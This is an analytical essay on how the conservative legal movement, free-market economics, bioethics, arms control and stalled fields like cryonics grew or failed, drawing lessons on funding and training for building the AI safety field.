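In 1980 Michael Horowitz, a former liberal Democrat, set out these failures in a report for the Scaife Foundation, a conservative funder, and made six recommendations. Conservatives needed a moral case that would let a young lawyer oppose the left and still feel like a decent person. They should organise by issue or function instead of by region, and put most of their organisations near Washington. They should depend less on business, whose money compromised their principles and reputation. They should compete with liberals in the universities, and prepare for a long intellectual contest instead of pursuing things that were easy to count, such as amicus briefs.

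The report reached many conservative donors, who cut grants for the activities Horowitz had criticised. By the 1990s they had moved the money to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers and law students, and to new law firms built on his principles, including the Center for Individual Rights (founded in 1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991). Both firms brought important cases to the Supreme Court and won some. According to Teles, none of the older firms came close to this record, despite millions of dollars from conservative patrons. The Institute for Justice also made use of a case it lost, *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for private development. The decision angered the public so much that many states passed laws restricting the practice.

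*The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement*, an article in The Atlantic, describes the report as more important than Powell's memorandum. The report may get slightly too much credit, since less famous reports reached similar conclusions and donors might have changed course without it. But seven years passed between the founding of the first firm and the report, and about ten more before the firms that replaced the first one were operating.

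### Henry Manne and the Olin Foundation

One part of the movement, law and economics, had succeeded without Horowitz's advice. It uses economic reasoning to explain and judge legal rules. In a negligence case, for example, economists would call someone careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a $100 railing would have removed a 1-in-50 chance of a $10,000 injury, the expected loss was $200, so the owner should have built it. To deter a crime, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the gain. A thief who expects to be caught one time in ten would need to face a penalty worth more than ten times the loot.

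Law and economics is not conservative in itself, and many of its leading scholars are liberals. But in the 1970s its scholars often used it to attack labour law and environmental regulation, which made it attractive to conservative funders. The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, partly through the same donors and thinkers who were promoting free-market economics. From 1969 Richard Posner, a Chicago law professor, applied it to one branch of law after another. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered that publishing was easy because so much was still unexplored. A major law review once accepted one of his articles four days after he had the idea.

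Henry Manne, a law professor, built the organisations of law and economics. He began with summer seminars that taught economics to other law professors. In 1973 he turned down an offer from Yale and went to the University of Miami, where he could run a centre as he liked. His Law and Economics Center opened there in 1974, moved to Emory University in 1980 and later settled at George Mason University, where Manne built the first law school with a curriculum centred on the subject. He also ran conferences, taught law to economists and set up fellowships that paid for economics students to take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools.

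His best-known programme was the Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which ran from 1976 to 1998. Manne paid for a stay at a beach hotel and invited the judges' families, but classes could run from nine in the morning until ten at night. The course lasted three weeks at first and never less than two. The teachers included the free-market economist Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, a liberal. George Priest, who taught there regularly, doubted that this made the course balanced, because the liberals had to teach neutral subjects. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended, including 67 on the courts of appeals and the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas.

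In the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative funder that had learned about law and economics from Henry Manne, set out to establish the field at the most prestigious law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools wanted to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989, Olin-funded programmes opened at Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto. From 1985 to 1989 Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to the field, or more than $9 million in 2017 dollars, and Olin remained its main funder for over a decade.

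### The Federalist Society

Conservative students at Yale, Harvard and Chicago founded the Federalist Society in 1982 because they felt like outsiders in liberal law schools. Antonin Scalia, then a professor at Chicago, put the groups at Yale and Chicago in touch and hosted the Harvard members at his home. The Society organises debates, lectures and conferences.

Teles identifies four functions of the Federalist Society. It recruits students and lawyers into the movement. It trains them through frequent debates, which teach them conservative legal ideas and make them confident in arguing for them, and by having them run chapters, which teaches them to lead. It makes conservative ideas more respectable in the places that decide which lawyers have prestige. It also builds networks, which Teles thinks may be its most important function. Without the Society, each new conservative project would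 have had to find its own lawyers, allies and donors.

The Reagan administration and the judges it appointed hired all of the Society's founders. Teles, quoted in Heilbrunn's (2010) review of his book, says young lawyers had learned that caution was the way to high office and now saw that a clear ideological position could help. The Society's membership rose sharply after the Senate rejected Robert Bork, a Reagan nominee to the Supreme Court, in 1987. By 2008 it had about 40,000 members, compared with roughly 410,000 in the American Bar Association.

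### How the institutions produced influence

Voter demand for legal change does not by itself produce the people who can achieve it. Ilya Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, considers this Teles's most important finding. A movement also needs trained advocates, law firms and judges, and someone has to pay to develop them years before they are useful. Conservatives never fully solved this problem. Somin notes that their lawyers did too little of the follow-up litigation that turns one famous victory into a rule that governments obey. Few of them wanted to do routine trial work, though many wanted to argue before the Supreme Court.

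The networks were by-products of seminars and debates. Professors and judges came to Manne's seminars because they found the ideas exciting, and most members went to Federalist Society meetings for the debates. The contacts they made there later helped officials find conservative candidates for judgeships and agency posts. Teles warns that imitators often make the mistake of trying to build the network directly. A dinner held only for networking is probably less attractive to the people worth meeting.

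Manne's courses also reduced stigma, because professors who used economic arguments were harder to dismiss as cranks when respected judges took those arguments seriously. The programmes at Harvard and Yale had the same effect. The Federalist Society reduced stigma too, but it also benefited from it. A former official in George W. Bush's administration told Teles that membership was a "costly signal of commitment" because law schools were so liberal. Officials checked whether candidates had attended the monthly lunches. If membership had been fully respectable, ambitious people without convictions would have joined as well, and membership would have been weaker evidence of commitment.

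Debate within the movement changed what its members believed. In the 1970s conservative lawyers mostly called for judicial restraint, the view that courts should defer to elected legislatures, but that view gave them little to ask a court for when a legislature passed a law they disliked. After years of debate in the Society and among conservative scholars, they turned to interpreting the Constitution by its authors' original intent, and then by its original meaning, roughly what its words meant to the public at the time. Teles says they abandoned restraint in the process. Some conservative lawyers dispute this and say restraint still has supporters among them.

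Finally, the donors funded many uncertain projects and watched the results. They accepted vague, distant goals when they trusted the person in charge, and they judged progress from their own contact with the movement instead of numerical targets. A donor who trusts a friend's judgement may keep paying for a failing project. The conservative foundations avoided the worst of this because they commissioned harsh criticism and stopped funding the work it condemned.

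### Did the seminars change judges' decisions?

Teles's evidence comes from documents and interviews, which show what people intended and believed but cannot measure effects on the law. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, the economists Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) tried to measure those effects. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2018) recounts in *Law and Economics* that they used freedom-of-information requests to learn which judges had attended Manne's institute. They then analysed the judges' decisions, using about 200,000 appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003.

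Comparing judges who attended with judges who never did would have been misleading. Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to go, and future attenders already used more economic language than their colleagues. Ash and colleagues therefore left out the judges who never attended and compared attenders with one another, using the fact that they attended in different years. In simplified form, their model is:

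outcome = judge's usual tendency + average for that court in that year + γ × after + error

Here "after" is 1 if the judge has already taken the course and 0 otherwise. The first term controls for everything constant about a judge, such as the president who appointed them, and the second controls for anything that affected the whole court that year. Courts assign most cases to judges at random, so trained judges should not have received unusual cases. γ measures how much a judge changed after the course, beyond any change among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years.

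The method works only if the year a judge attended was unrelated to changes in the judge's views. Henry Butler (1999), in *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges*, reports that the organisers invited every federal judge and admitted them in order of application. From 1977 to the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could take, and late applicants had to wait for another session. Butler used to direct the programme, so he had an interest in describing admissions as impartial. But the data are consistent with his account, since the party of the president who appointed a judge did not predict the year the judge attended.

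The table gives the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Change after attending | First five or six years | All years |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals opinions, in standard deviations | +0.36 (0.13) | +0.03 (0.10) |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies, in percentage points | +16 (7) | +17 (5) |
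| Conservative votes in labour and regulation cases, in points | +30 (13) | +5 (7) |
| Conservative votes in other cases, in points | +6 (7) | +3 (5) |
| Prison given for a non-drug crime, in points | +8 (3) | – |
| Prison given for a drug crime, in points | +5 (5) | – |

The judges' votes moved in the areas that law and economics criticised and hardly at all in others, which fits what they were taught. Across all crimes, trained judges became 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, against an average rate of about 44 percent. Their sentences also grew about 20 percent longer, although this estimate is less reliable. The effect was weaker for drug crimes, and Friedman, one of the teachers, wanted to legalise drugs. Democratic appointees valued the course too. Judge Robert Carter, who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists he met had "Neanderthal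 views on race and social policy", but said they taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain.

Selection is still the main worry. Judges' votes against the agencies were already changing in the three years before they attended, as one would expect if judges who were becoming more conservative signed up. The trend disappears when Ash et al. control for the share of a judge's colleagues who had attended, or allow each judge a separate trend, but they concede they cannot rule out selection. The findings on language and on votes against agencies also hold only when the data are weighted so that every judge counts equally each year.

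The size of the effect on agency votes is hard to believe. Judges in the full sample voted against these agencies about 87 percent of the time, and judges who later attended began about four points below colleagues who never did. Adding 16 points would mean trained judges voted against the agencies almost every time. Averages may differ in the smaller sample used for the estimate, but the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

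Ash and colleagues also calculate that the programme could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting on the appeals courts. They multiply the 5-point effect across all years by the 40 percent of judges who attended, which gives 2 points out of a rise of 20. They chose the smallest of their estimates to be cautious, but its standard error is 7 points, so the true share could be zero or several times larger.

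Ash and colleagues dropped some claims they had made in earlier drafts. In a 2017 draft, they reported that judges picked up economic language from trained colleagues, but they found little evidence of this in their final analysis. In a 2022 draft, they reported that training led judges to favour weaker antitrust enforcement, but the main test in the later version has only about 100 antitrust cases and mixed results. The economist Siying Cao studied the language of federal district court opinions and found that a judge's law school education predicted economic reasoning but later judicial training did not. This conflicts with Ash and colleagues' finding that the course affected language in district courts.

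Even a correct estimate would include effects beyond those of the two weeks of lectures. Manne's centre kept sending the judges material and inviting them to further events. Republican appointees who attended became more likely to join the Federalist Society, and judges who had attended hired more clerks from George Mason's law school. This makes it hard to tell whether economic arguments alone persuaded the judges, but it matters less to a funder, who would be paying for the combined effect.

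### Money, presidents and missing allies

Law and economics suited rich people. Rick Perlstein, a historian of American conservatism, argued in Farrell's online seminar on Teles's book that interests "have much more motor force in politics" than ideas. Manne's fundraising supports this argument. He asked 11 large corporations for $10,000 each, with heavy emphasis on antitrust law, and all 11 paid within weeks. Muehlhauser similarly suggests that the methods behind the rise of free-market economics may not work for ideas that do not benefit the wealthy.

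But business also paid for the regional law firms, which failed. Corporate money therefore cannot explain why some parts of the movement did so much better than others, although it may explain how the movement survived a decade of mistakes. Somin concludes that even pro-market legal groups must keep their distance from business. AI safety also has rich donors, but strict rules for advanced AI would probably be profitable for far fewer companies than weak antitrust enforcement is, so AI safety groups cannot expect every company they ask to donate.

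Presidential appointments are a better rival explanation. Only presidents can nominate federal judges, and Republicans held the White House for 20 of the 28 years from 1981 to 2009. Mark Tushnet's *What Consequences Do Ideas Have?* (2008) ties the movement's rise closely to the collapse of the New Deal political order and to Reagan's success. It also ranks law and economics in the universities below the law firms and the Federalist Society in importance. If Tushnet is right, economists have measured the effects of the least important of the three. Even if the programme produced a tenth of the rise in conservative voting, new appointments are the most likely source of the rest.

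Republican presidents before 1981 had appointed judges who disappointed conservatives. The movement changed which candidates a president could find and which ones conservatives would accept. In 2005 George W. Bush nominated Harriet Miers, whose main qualification was loyalty to him, to the Supreme Court. City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business* describes the protest from conservative lawyers, who had spent 30 years preparing better candidates. Miers withdrew, and Bush nominated Samuel Alito, whom those lawyers trusted. The lawyers still needed a Republican president to put anyone on the Court, but they could block his choice and offer another.

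Teles has little to say about religious and social conservatives. Somin calls this perhaps the book's most important shortcoming, because libertarian lawyers wanted courts to limit what governments could do, while social conservatives wanted courts to let governments ban abortion and pornography. A lesson from one group may therefore not apply to the other. The Federalist Society had members from both, and the Pacific Legal Foundation's *The public interest*, a review of two books on the movement, credits the legal scholar Ann Southworth with showing how the Society served as common ground, at least in theory. The omission looks larger now than it did in 2008, because the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights since 1973, in 2022, and Teles's account does not explain how conservatives won that case.

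The movement did all this from a weaker position than liberals, who had the Ford Foundation, most law faculties, the leaders of the bar and far more litigation groups. It gained ground without matching its opponents' spending, which supports the case for institution building. Liberals' advantages also limit how much success the movement can claim. Teles concluded that conservatives had brought competition to the legal profession but had not yet become a new establishment.

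The ideas may also have spread partly by themselves. Sara Mayeux's *Three Ways of Explaining the Rise of "Law and Economics"* compares Teles's account with those of the historian Daniel Rodgers and the law professor Brad Snyder. Rodgers sees law and economics as one result of a broad turn towards markets after the economic turmoil of the 1970s. Snyder attributes its rise to a generation of young professors who were tired of their teachers' caution. Mayeux suggests combining the accounts, so that the times made the ideas attractive and Manne's programmes carried them to people who would not have looked for them. I find no way in the record to separate the two effects, since we can't observe the 1970s without Manne.

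### What survives the objections

The best evidence for Teles's argument comes from comparisons inside the movement. The early regional firms and later firms such as the Institute for Justice had the same opponents and some of the same kinds of donor, but only the later firms won important cases. However, the later firms argued before courts to which Reagan and George H. W. Bush had appointed many judges, so they might have done better than the regional firms even with the same strategy.

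The movement probably needed both elections and institutions, and had to build the institutions first. The students who founded the Federalist Society in 1982 could not have known who would be president in 2005. Teles also warns against copying the organisations, because each one addressed a particular weakness of conservatives in a profession that liberals ran. An AI safety group that founded its own version of the Federalist Society would be addressing the problem conservatives had in 1982 rather than its own.

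The timetable is the hardest part to transfer to AI safety. Manne began training federal judges in 1976 and took 14 years to reach 40 percent of them. Because these judges have life tenure, one who took the course at 50 might go on writing opinions for another 25 years, and other courts would cite them after that. AI safety fellowships mostly place staff in government, who may leave after a few years or lose their jobs when the administration changes. Each person trained would therefore have fewer years of influence, unless they kept in touch and came back to government.

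## Which other fields grew, which stalled, and why

People study the conservative legal movement because it succeeded. A funder who copies its methods assumes they would also have worked for people with other ideas, other donors and worse luck. Muehlhauser's 2017 study, meant to guide Open Philanthropy's AI grants, allows a partial test of that assumption because it also covers bioethics, free-market economics, geriatrics, environmentalism, animal advocacy and two fields that had stalled.

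Bioethics was the only field he examined fairly thoroughly, and even there he wrote that his account "might be substantially wrong". He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the legal movement, and he thought his impressions of most of the other fields were even more likely to be wrong. His main conclusion is that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a young field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. The strength of this conclusion depends on which fields he looked at.

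### What success stories leave out

Muehlhauser took his candidates from Open Philanthropy's earlier research on foundations, an almanac of American philanthropy and suggestions from colleagues. Sources like these contain mostly successes, because few people write the history of a field that never got going. The resulting selection bias can be large.

| | Fields | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
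|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran fellowships | 900 | 45 | 855 | 5% |
| Ran none | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Suppose historians write only about the 55 successes. Their readers will find fellowships in 45 of them, or 82 percent, and will probably conclude that a new field can hardly succeed without fellowships. Yet the fields with fellowships succeeded half as often as those without. Fellowships are common among the successes because nine in ten fields ran them, including many that failed. They would appear in most success stories unless they cut a field's chances of success by more than a factor of nine.

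Reading about a few failures would not correct the mistake. If we picked ten successes and ten failures at random from this table, we should expect to find fellowships in about eight of the successes and nine of the failures, a difference too small to notice. A handful of case studies therefore can't establish that fellowships work. They can show how fellowships worked in one place, and a single counterexample can refute the claim that some condition is necessary.

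The same problem affects Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, an earlier essay on a casebook of foundation grants. The essay often agrees that a foundation picked an important and overlooked problem, but it finds few strategies that look clever or crucial, and suggests that the choice of sector may matter most. That may be right, but a casebook of successes can't test it, because other foundations may have chosen the same sectors and failed.

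### Five fields compared

The table shows how many years passed between a field's first organised efforts and its first large effect on policy or professional practice. The dates are approximate.

| Field | Who paid | Who gained materially | Relations with established experts | Event that opened the door | Years to influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-market economics | Volker Fund, Swiss donors, later big business | Large companies and rich people | A minority inside economics, with good university posts | Economic crises of the 1970s | About 40 |
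| Bioethics | Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations, a federal humanities agency | No large industry | Annoyed doctors, who had neglected the subject | Research scandals and new treatments | 10 to 15 |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Mostly private donors | Nobody yet | Hostile chemists | None | No large effect by 2017, after about 30 |
| Cryonics | Mostly private donors | Nobody yet | Hostile cryobiologists | None | No large effect by 2017, after about 50 |
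| Nuclear arms control | Mostly government, some foundations | Both superpowers, through lower costs and risks | Included leading physicists; many officers were sceptical | Soviet missile progress after 1957 | About 15 |

### Free-market economics

In 1938, twenty-six scholars and writers met in Paris to discuss a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. They wanted a path between nineteenth-century laissez-faire and socialism, and one of them coined the word "neoliberalism" for it. The Second World War interrupted their work. The economist Friedrich Hayek resumed it after his 1944 book *The Road to Serfdom* made him famous, and in 1947 he gathered sympathetic thinkers at Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland, where they founded the Mont Pelerin Society.

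The 1947 Mont Pèlerin meeting nearly didn't happen, and Hayek told the participants it was "purely accidental that we managed to get funds." *Mont Pèlerin 1947* (Caldwell, 2020) recounts that he first asked the Volker Fund, a charity in Kansas City, for $500,000 to set up a permanent society, and that its president turned him down within a month. A Swiss businessman then gave Hayek money he had raised for a journal that fell through. The Volker Fund agreed to pay for the Americans' travel, but a few months before the meeting its president reported that some directors objected violently to one or two of the guests, and he asked for a committee to vet the list. Hayek, who had already sent the invitations, replied that the meeting was hardly worth holding without the Americans and that the Swiss money might disappear if he postponed it. The fund paid for everyone he named.

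Hayek also kept business at a distance. He would not invite an executive of the chemical company DuPont as a full participant, because the organisers wanted only scholars and writers so that nobody would think companies were behind the meeting. He warned the Volker Fund not to expect quick results, but it kept funding individual scholars. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *William Volker Fund*, it financed the fellowship that let Hayek teach at the University of Chicago, supported the economist Ludwig von Mises at New York University, and sponsored the 1956 lectures that Milton Friedman turned into *Capitalism and Freedom*. The Roundtable is an association of donors, so it has a reason to give donors credit, but the Volker Fund's payments are easier to trace than the Mont Pelerin Society's influence. DeSmog's *The Mont Pelerin Society (MPS)* quotes a 1995 history that gives the society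 "no demonstrably proven role in world affairs". Since the society took no official positions, it would have left few traces even if its members learned a great deal there.

The founders of the Mont Pelerin Society disagreed a great deal. Before the first meeting, Mises told Hayek that several of the guests were too willing to compromise with state intervention, while the philosopher Karl Popper wanted Hayek to invite some socialists. *Mountain Views*, a review in The Nation, credits the historian Angus Burgin with challenging the usual picture of the society as a group of passionate enemies of the welfare state. If Burgin is right, the founders were still working out what they believed and had no finished programme to promote.

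In the 1970s prices and unemployment rose together, and the international system of fixed exchange rates collapsed. Many people saw this as a failure of Keynesian economics, which recommends managing demand through government spending and taxes and had guided most Western governments since the Second World War. Free-market economists already had an alternative, and they had supporters in universities and government. Within about a decade they were advising Chile's government, Paul Volcker was running the US central bank, and Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan had won office.

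Muehlhauser thinks this familiar story leaves out a lot of luck and, above all, big business, whose gains from free-market ideas may be the biggest reason those ideas succeeded. But companies would have gained from lower taxes and lighter regulation in 1950 as well as in 1980, so their interests alone can't explain the timing. Big business began spending aggressively on these ideas mainly in the 1970s, when there were trained economists and worked-out proposals to fund. By contrast, when many people blamed free-market policies for the 2008 financial crisis, no rival school was ready to take over, and the policies largely survived.

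### Bioethics

American doctors once had sole charge of medical ethics. In the 1960s, new treatments such as heart transplants raised questions that doctors had not faced before. In 1972 the press revealed that government researchers at Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Most doctors regarded ethical questions like these as a distraction from practising medicine. Theologians and philosophers began to work on them full-time and called themselves bioethicists. By the time government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists had already published on these questions and built a reputation.

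Foundations paid for much of the growth of bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation provided early money for the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, which published the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation gave $1.35 million for an institute at Georgetown University that opened in 1971 and within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Some of its early staff wrote the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on human subjects, and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million in funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s played a major role in remaking medical ethics. He thinks the funders did the obvious things and "got lucky" with how much resulted.

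None of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 percent of medical schools did. Doctors had written no textbooks for these courses, so instructors used the bioethicists' book. A generation of students learned to reason from its four principles of autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics whom Muehlhauser quotes, explains why this happened in the United States. European countries had the same new treatments and similar moral problems, but their medical associations had never stopped making authoritative statements on ethics. The American Medical Association stopped in 1903 and left each doctor to interpret its principles personally. The Dutch authorities negotiated rules for euthanasia with the Royal Dutch Medical Association and involved no bioethicists in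 any major decision. In the United States, officials and judges who wanted an authority on such questions had to look outside the medical profession.

This is the best evidence in any of the five cases, because it compares places where bioethicists gained authority with places where they didn't. Countries differ in many other ways, including how readily their citizens go to court, but the comparison makes it unlikely that new technology or scandal alone created the opening. Foundations probably couldn't have bought the same influence for $20 million in the Netherlands.

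### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. It began in the 1960s, but by 2017 companies had preserved only about 250 people. Since the mid-1980s, supporters of the engineer Eric Drexler have promoted molecular nanotechnology, his proposal for tiny machines that would build objects by bonding atoms one at a time. When the US government began funding nanotechnology on a large scale in the early 2000s, it largely excluded Drexler, and the money went to chemistry and materials science.

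Muehlhauser found that advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had made similar mistakes. They wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they got a lot of press. They also spoke dismissively of scientists in neighbouring fields, from whom they could most easily have recruited talent and money. Those scientists resented seeing an unproven idea get more coverage than their own work, and some wrongly suspected that the coverage had brought large grants. According to one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, cryobiologists kept calling cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, and changed their professional society's bylaws to shut them out. By the same account, cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own.

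Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology may have stalled simply because nobody knows how to revive a frozen person or build Drexler's machines. Muehlhauser concedes that doubts about feasibility may be the whole explanation. Selection bias also distorts the record, because historians rarely write about fields that fail quietly. If 20 of 100 failed fields had courted the public, and historians wrote about 10 of those but only 2 of the other 80, then 10 of the 12 recorded failures would have sought publicity, compared with a fifth of all failures.

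The successful fields also broke both rules. *Reader's Digest* published a condensed version of *The Road to Serfdom* for a mass audience two years before Hayek's meeting at Mont Pèlerin, but Hayek was already a respected economist. Bioethicists annoyed doctors and still succeeded, because their authority came from courts, commissions and universities, which didn't need doctors' permission. Cryonicists, by contrast, depended on the cryobiologists they had offended, who controlled the professional societies and had influence over suppliers.

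### Nuclear arms control

The arms controllers resemble AI safety researchers more closely than people in the other four fields do. They were a small group of experts who feared that a new technology could kill a large share of humanity. One of them, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, ran the staff of a 1957 government study on defending the United States against nuclear attack and came away convinced that nobody could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war. He and others looked for a policy between trying to win the arms race and abolishing the weapons.

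Their central idea was that defences can make both sides less safe. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 90 percent of the other side's. The victim would still have 100 left, enough to destroy the attacker's cities, so neither side attacks. Now suppose one side builds a defence that can stop 100 missiles. That side could strike first and escape retaliation. Knowing this, the other side would have a reason to build more missiles or to strike before the defence was ready. Both sides therefore gain by agreeing to stay vulnerable.

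Much of this theory took shape at a 1960 summer study in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012), the participants included Wiesner, the economist Thomas Schelling and the physicist Hans Bethe. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security* recounts that President Kennedy called the resulting journal issue the "Bible" on the subject. The Academy organised the project, so its account is naturally favourable.

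Adler (1992) describes in *The emergence of cooperation* how the US government then adopted the experts' theory as its basis for negotiation and how the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences. As late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had publicly argued that such defences saved lives and did not drive the arms race. Adler stresses that the experts belonged to several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. Some scientists who wanted complete disarmament, for example, supported arms control as a temporary measure.

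Peter Haas, who popularised the term epistemic community, edited the collection in which Adler's article appeared. Its opening essay, *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), explains how such groups gain influence. Leaders facing a problem they don't understand ask specialists to interpret it and give them posts, from which the specialists can build their views into institutions. But Haas concedes that how far governments follow the experts still depends strongly on the balance of power among states. The treaty may be an example. Missile defences were expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them by adding cheaper missiles, so two evenly matched governments might have agreed to limit them without the experts' theory. Adler has only one pair of superpowers to study, so he can't compare them with a pair that lacked the experts.

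The case has attracted readers who care about AI. *Linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends Adler's article because its scientists and strategists were "in many ways similar" to effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. The resemblance is weaker on one important point, because many of Adler's group already had access to government. Wiesner and Bethe both sat on the first President's Science Advisory Committee, set up in 1957, before they went to Cambridge, and government laboratories and advisory bodies had employed many of the others.

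Fellowship programmes did not produce the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty either. The Ford Foundation had paid for a small study group at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s, but it began its large grants for university arms control centres in 1973, the year after the signing. Those centres trained the next generation of specialists. Keeping the field's influence proved harder than winning it. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the last binding limits on US and Russian strategic weapons lapsed in February 2026. By then the MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's largest private funders, had decided to stop funding it.

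### Which conditions recur

All three successful fields gained influence after an outside crisis. This alone is weak evidence, because crises are common and reviewers of the advocacy coalition framework found outside events just as often where policy had not changed. A crisis seems to matter most when it leaves a role unfilled. Keynesian economists held their role until the events of the 1970s discredited them. American doctors had never filled the role of public authority on medical ethics, and in the 1950s no established profession knew how to prevent a war between two nuclear powers. In each case someone also had a proposal ready, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts.

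A rich beneficiary helps a field grow but is not necessary. Free-market economics had the richest backers of the five and took the longest to succeed, because its rivals already held the posts it wanted. Bioethics and arms control succeeded without an industry behind them. Environmentalism often cost big companies money, yet it grew very quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly on small donations. It won one of its greatest victories almost by accident, as the big environmental groups played basically no part in passing the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which made federal agencies report on the environmental effects of major projects. The groups later realised they could sue agencies for missing or inadequate reports, and the courts read the Act's vague wording broadly.

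A funder can also pay to enlarge an existing field. The John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million on American geriatrics by 2012, several times what foundations spent on early bioethics, even after allowing for inflation. Muehlhauser has little doubt that the specialty would have grown much more slowly without this funding.

By these standards, AI safety's position is mixed. Some of the people who build advanced AI share its worries, while cryonics had no such support among cryobiologists, and a serious accident could supply the crisis. But AI companies already fill the role that AI safety wants. They employ their own safety teams, write their own standards and decide when a model is ready for release, which makes them more like the Dutch doctors than the American ones. As long as officials accept the companies as the authority on safety, outside experts may be limited to a minor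 advisory role, as European bioethicists were. An accident that discredited the companies' judgement would change this, provided the outside experts already had tests and standards that a regulator could adopt.

The failures support only limited advice. Advocates should avoid insulting the experts whose jobs, journals and equipment they need, which for AI safety means machine-learning researchers. This takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even on thin evidence. Two stalled fields are not enough evidence to justify keeping quiet until the technical work is done, because advocates could miss the chance to influence the important laws if those are written in the next few years.

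## The AI safety field and the time it needs

Open Philanthropy has made AI grants since 2015, when perhaps 30 people worked on severe risks from AI. It was already trying to build a field when Muehlhauser wrote his history of other fields in 2017. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and most of its money still comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

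### People and money

The usual figure for the size of the field comes from a 2025 count, which estimated about 600 full-time equivalent workers in technical safety research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same analyst had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. For the 2025 count, the analyst listed 119 organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. The guesses for AI companies are the least reliable. Some readers thought the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were much too low, and one person who keeps separate spreadsheets estimates that about half of all safety workers are at Anthropic.

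The analyst calculated growth of 21 percent a year in technical work and about 30 percent in non-technical work. Both rates are probably too low, because the analyst assumed that every organisation has had as many staff since it opened as it has now, which overstates the size of the field in the early years. Growth from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 would be 40 percent a year, but part of that increase comes from organisations the analyst missed the first time.

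Funding has grown much faster than staff. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion, about six times the 2024 total, and it committed $352 million in August alone. A workforce growing at 30 percent a year would grow by 69 percent over the same two years.

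The largest of these grants, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Resolution opened in June 2026 and announced the grant in July. Pirate Wires (2026) puts the sum at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit. Adjusted for inflation, it is comparable to the upper end of Muehlhauser's estimate of what foundations spent on bioethics in the field's first decade. According to Resolution, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which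 tracks the progress of AI.

### Training, fellowships and testing institutes

Several programmes bring newcomers into the field. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, ARENA teaches engineering skills, and MATS pairs trainees with established researchers. *Field Building Analysis*, a machine-compiled wiki page and so a weak source, reports that 37 percent of one BlueDot cohort from 2022 went on to work full-time in AI safety. It puts the cost of each career change at between $5,000 and $40,000, depending on the programme. These figures don't measure the effect of the training, because people who sign up are often already thinking of changing jobs. If half of them would have moved anyway, the cost per additional worker doubles. Even at $80,000 each, a thousand additional workers would cost less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

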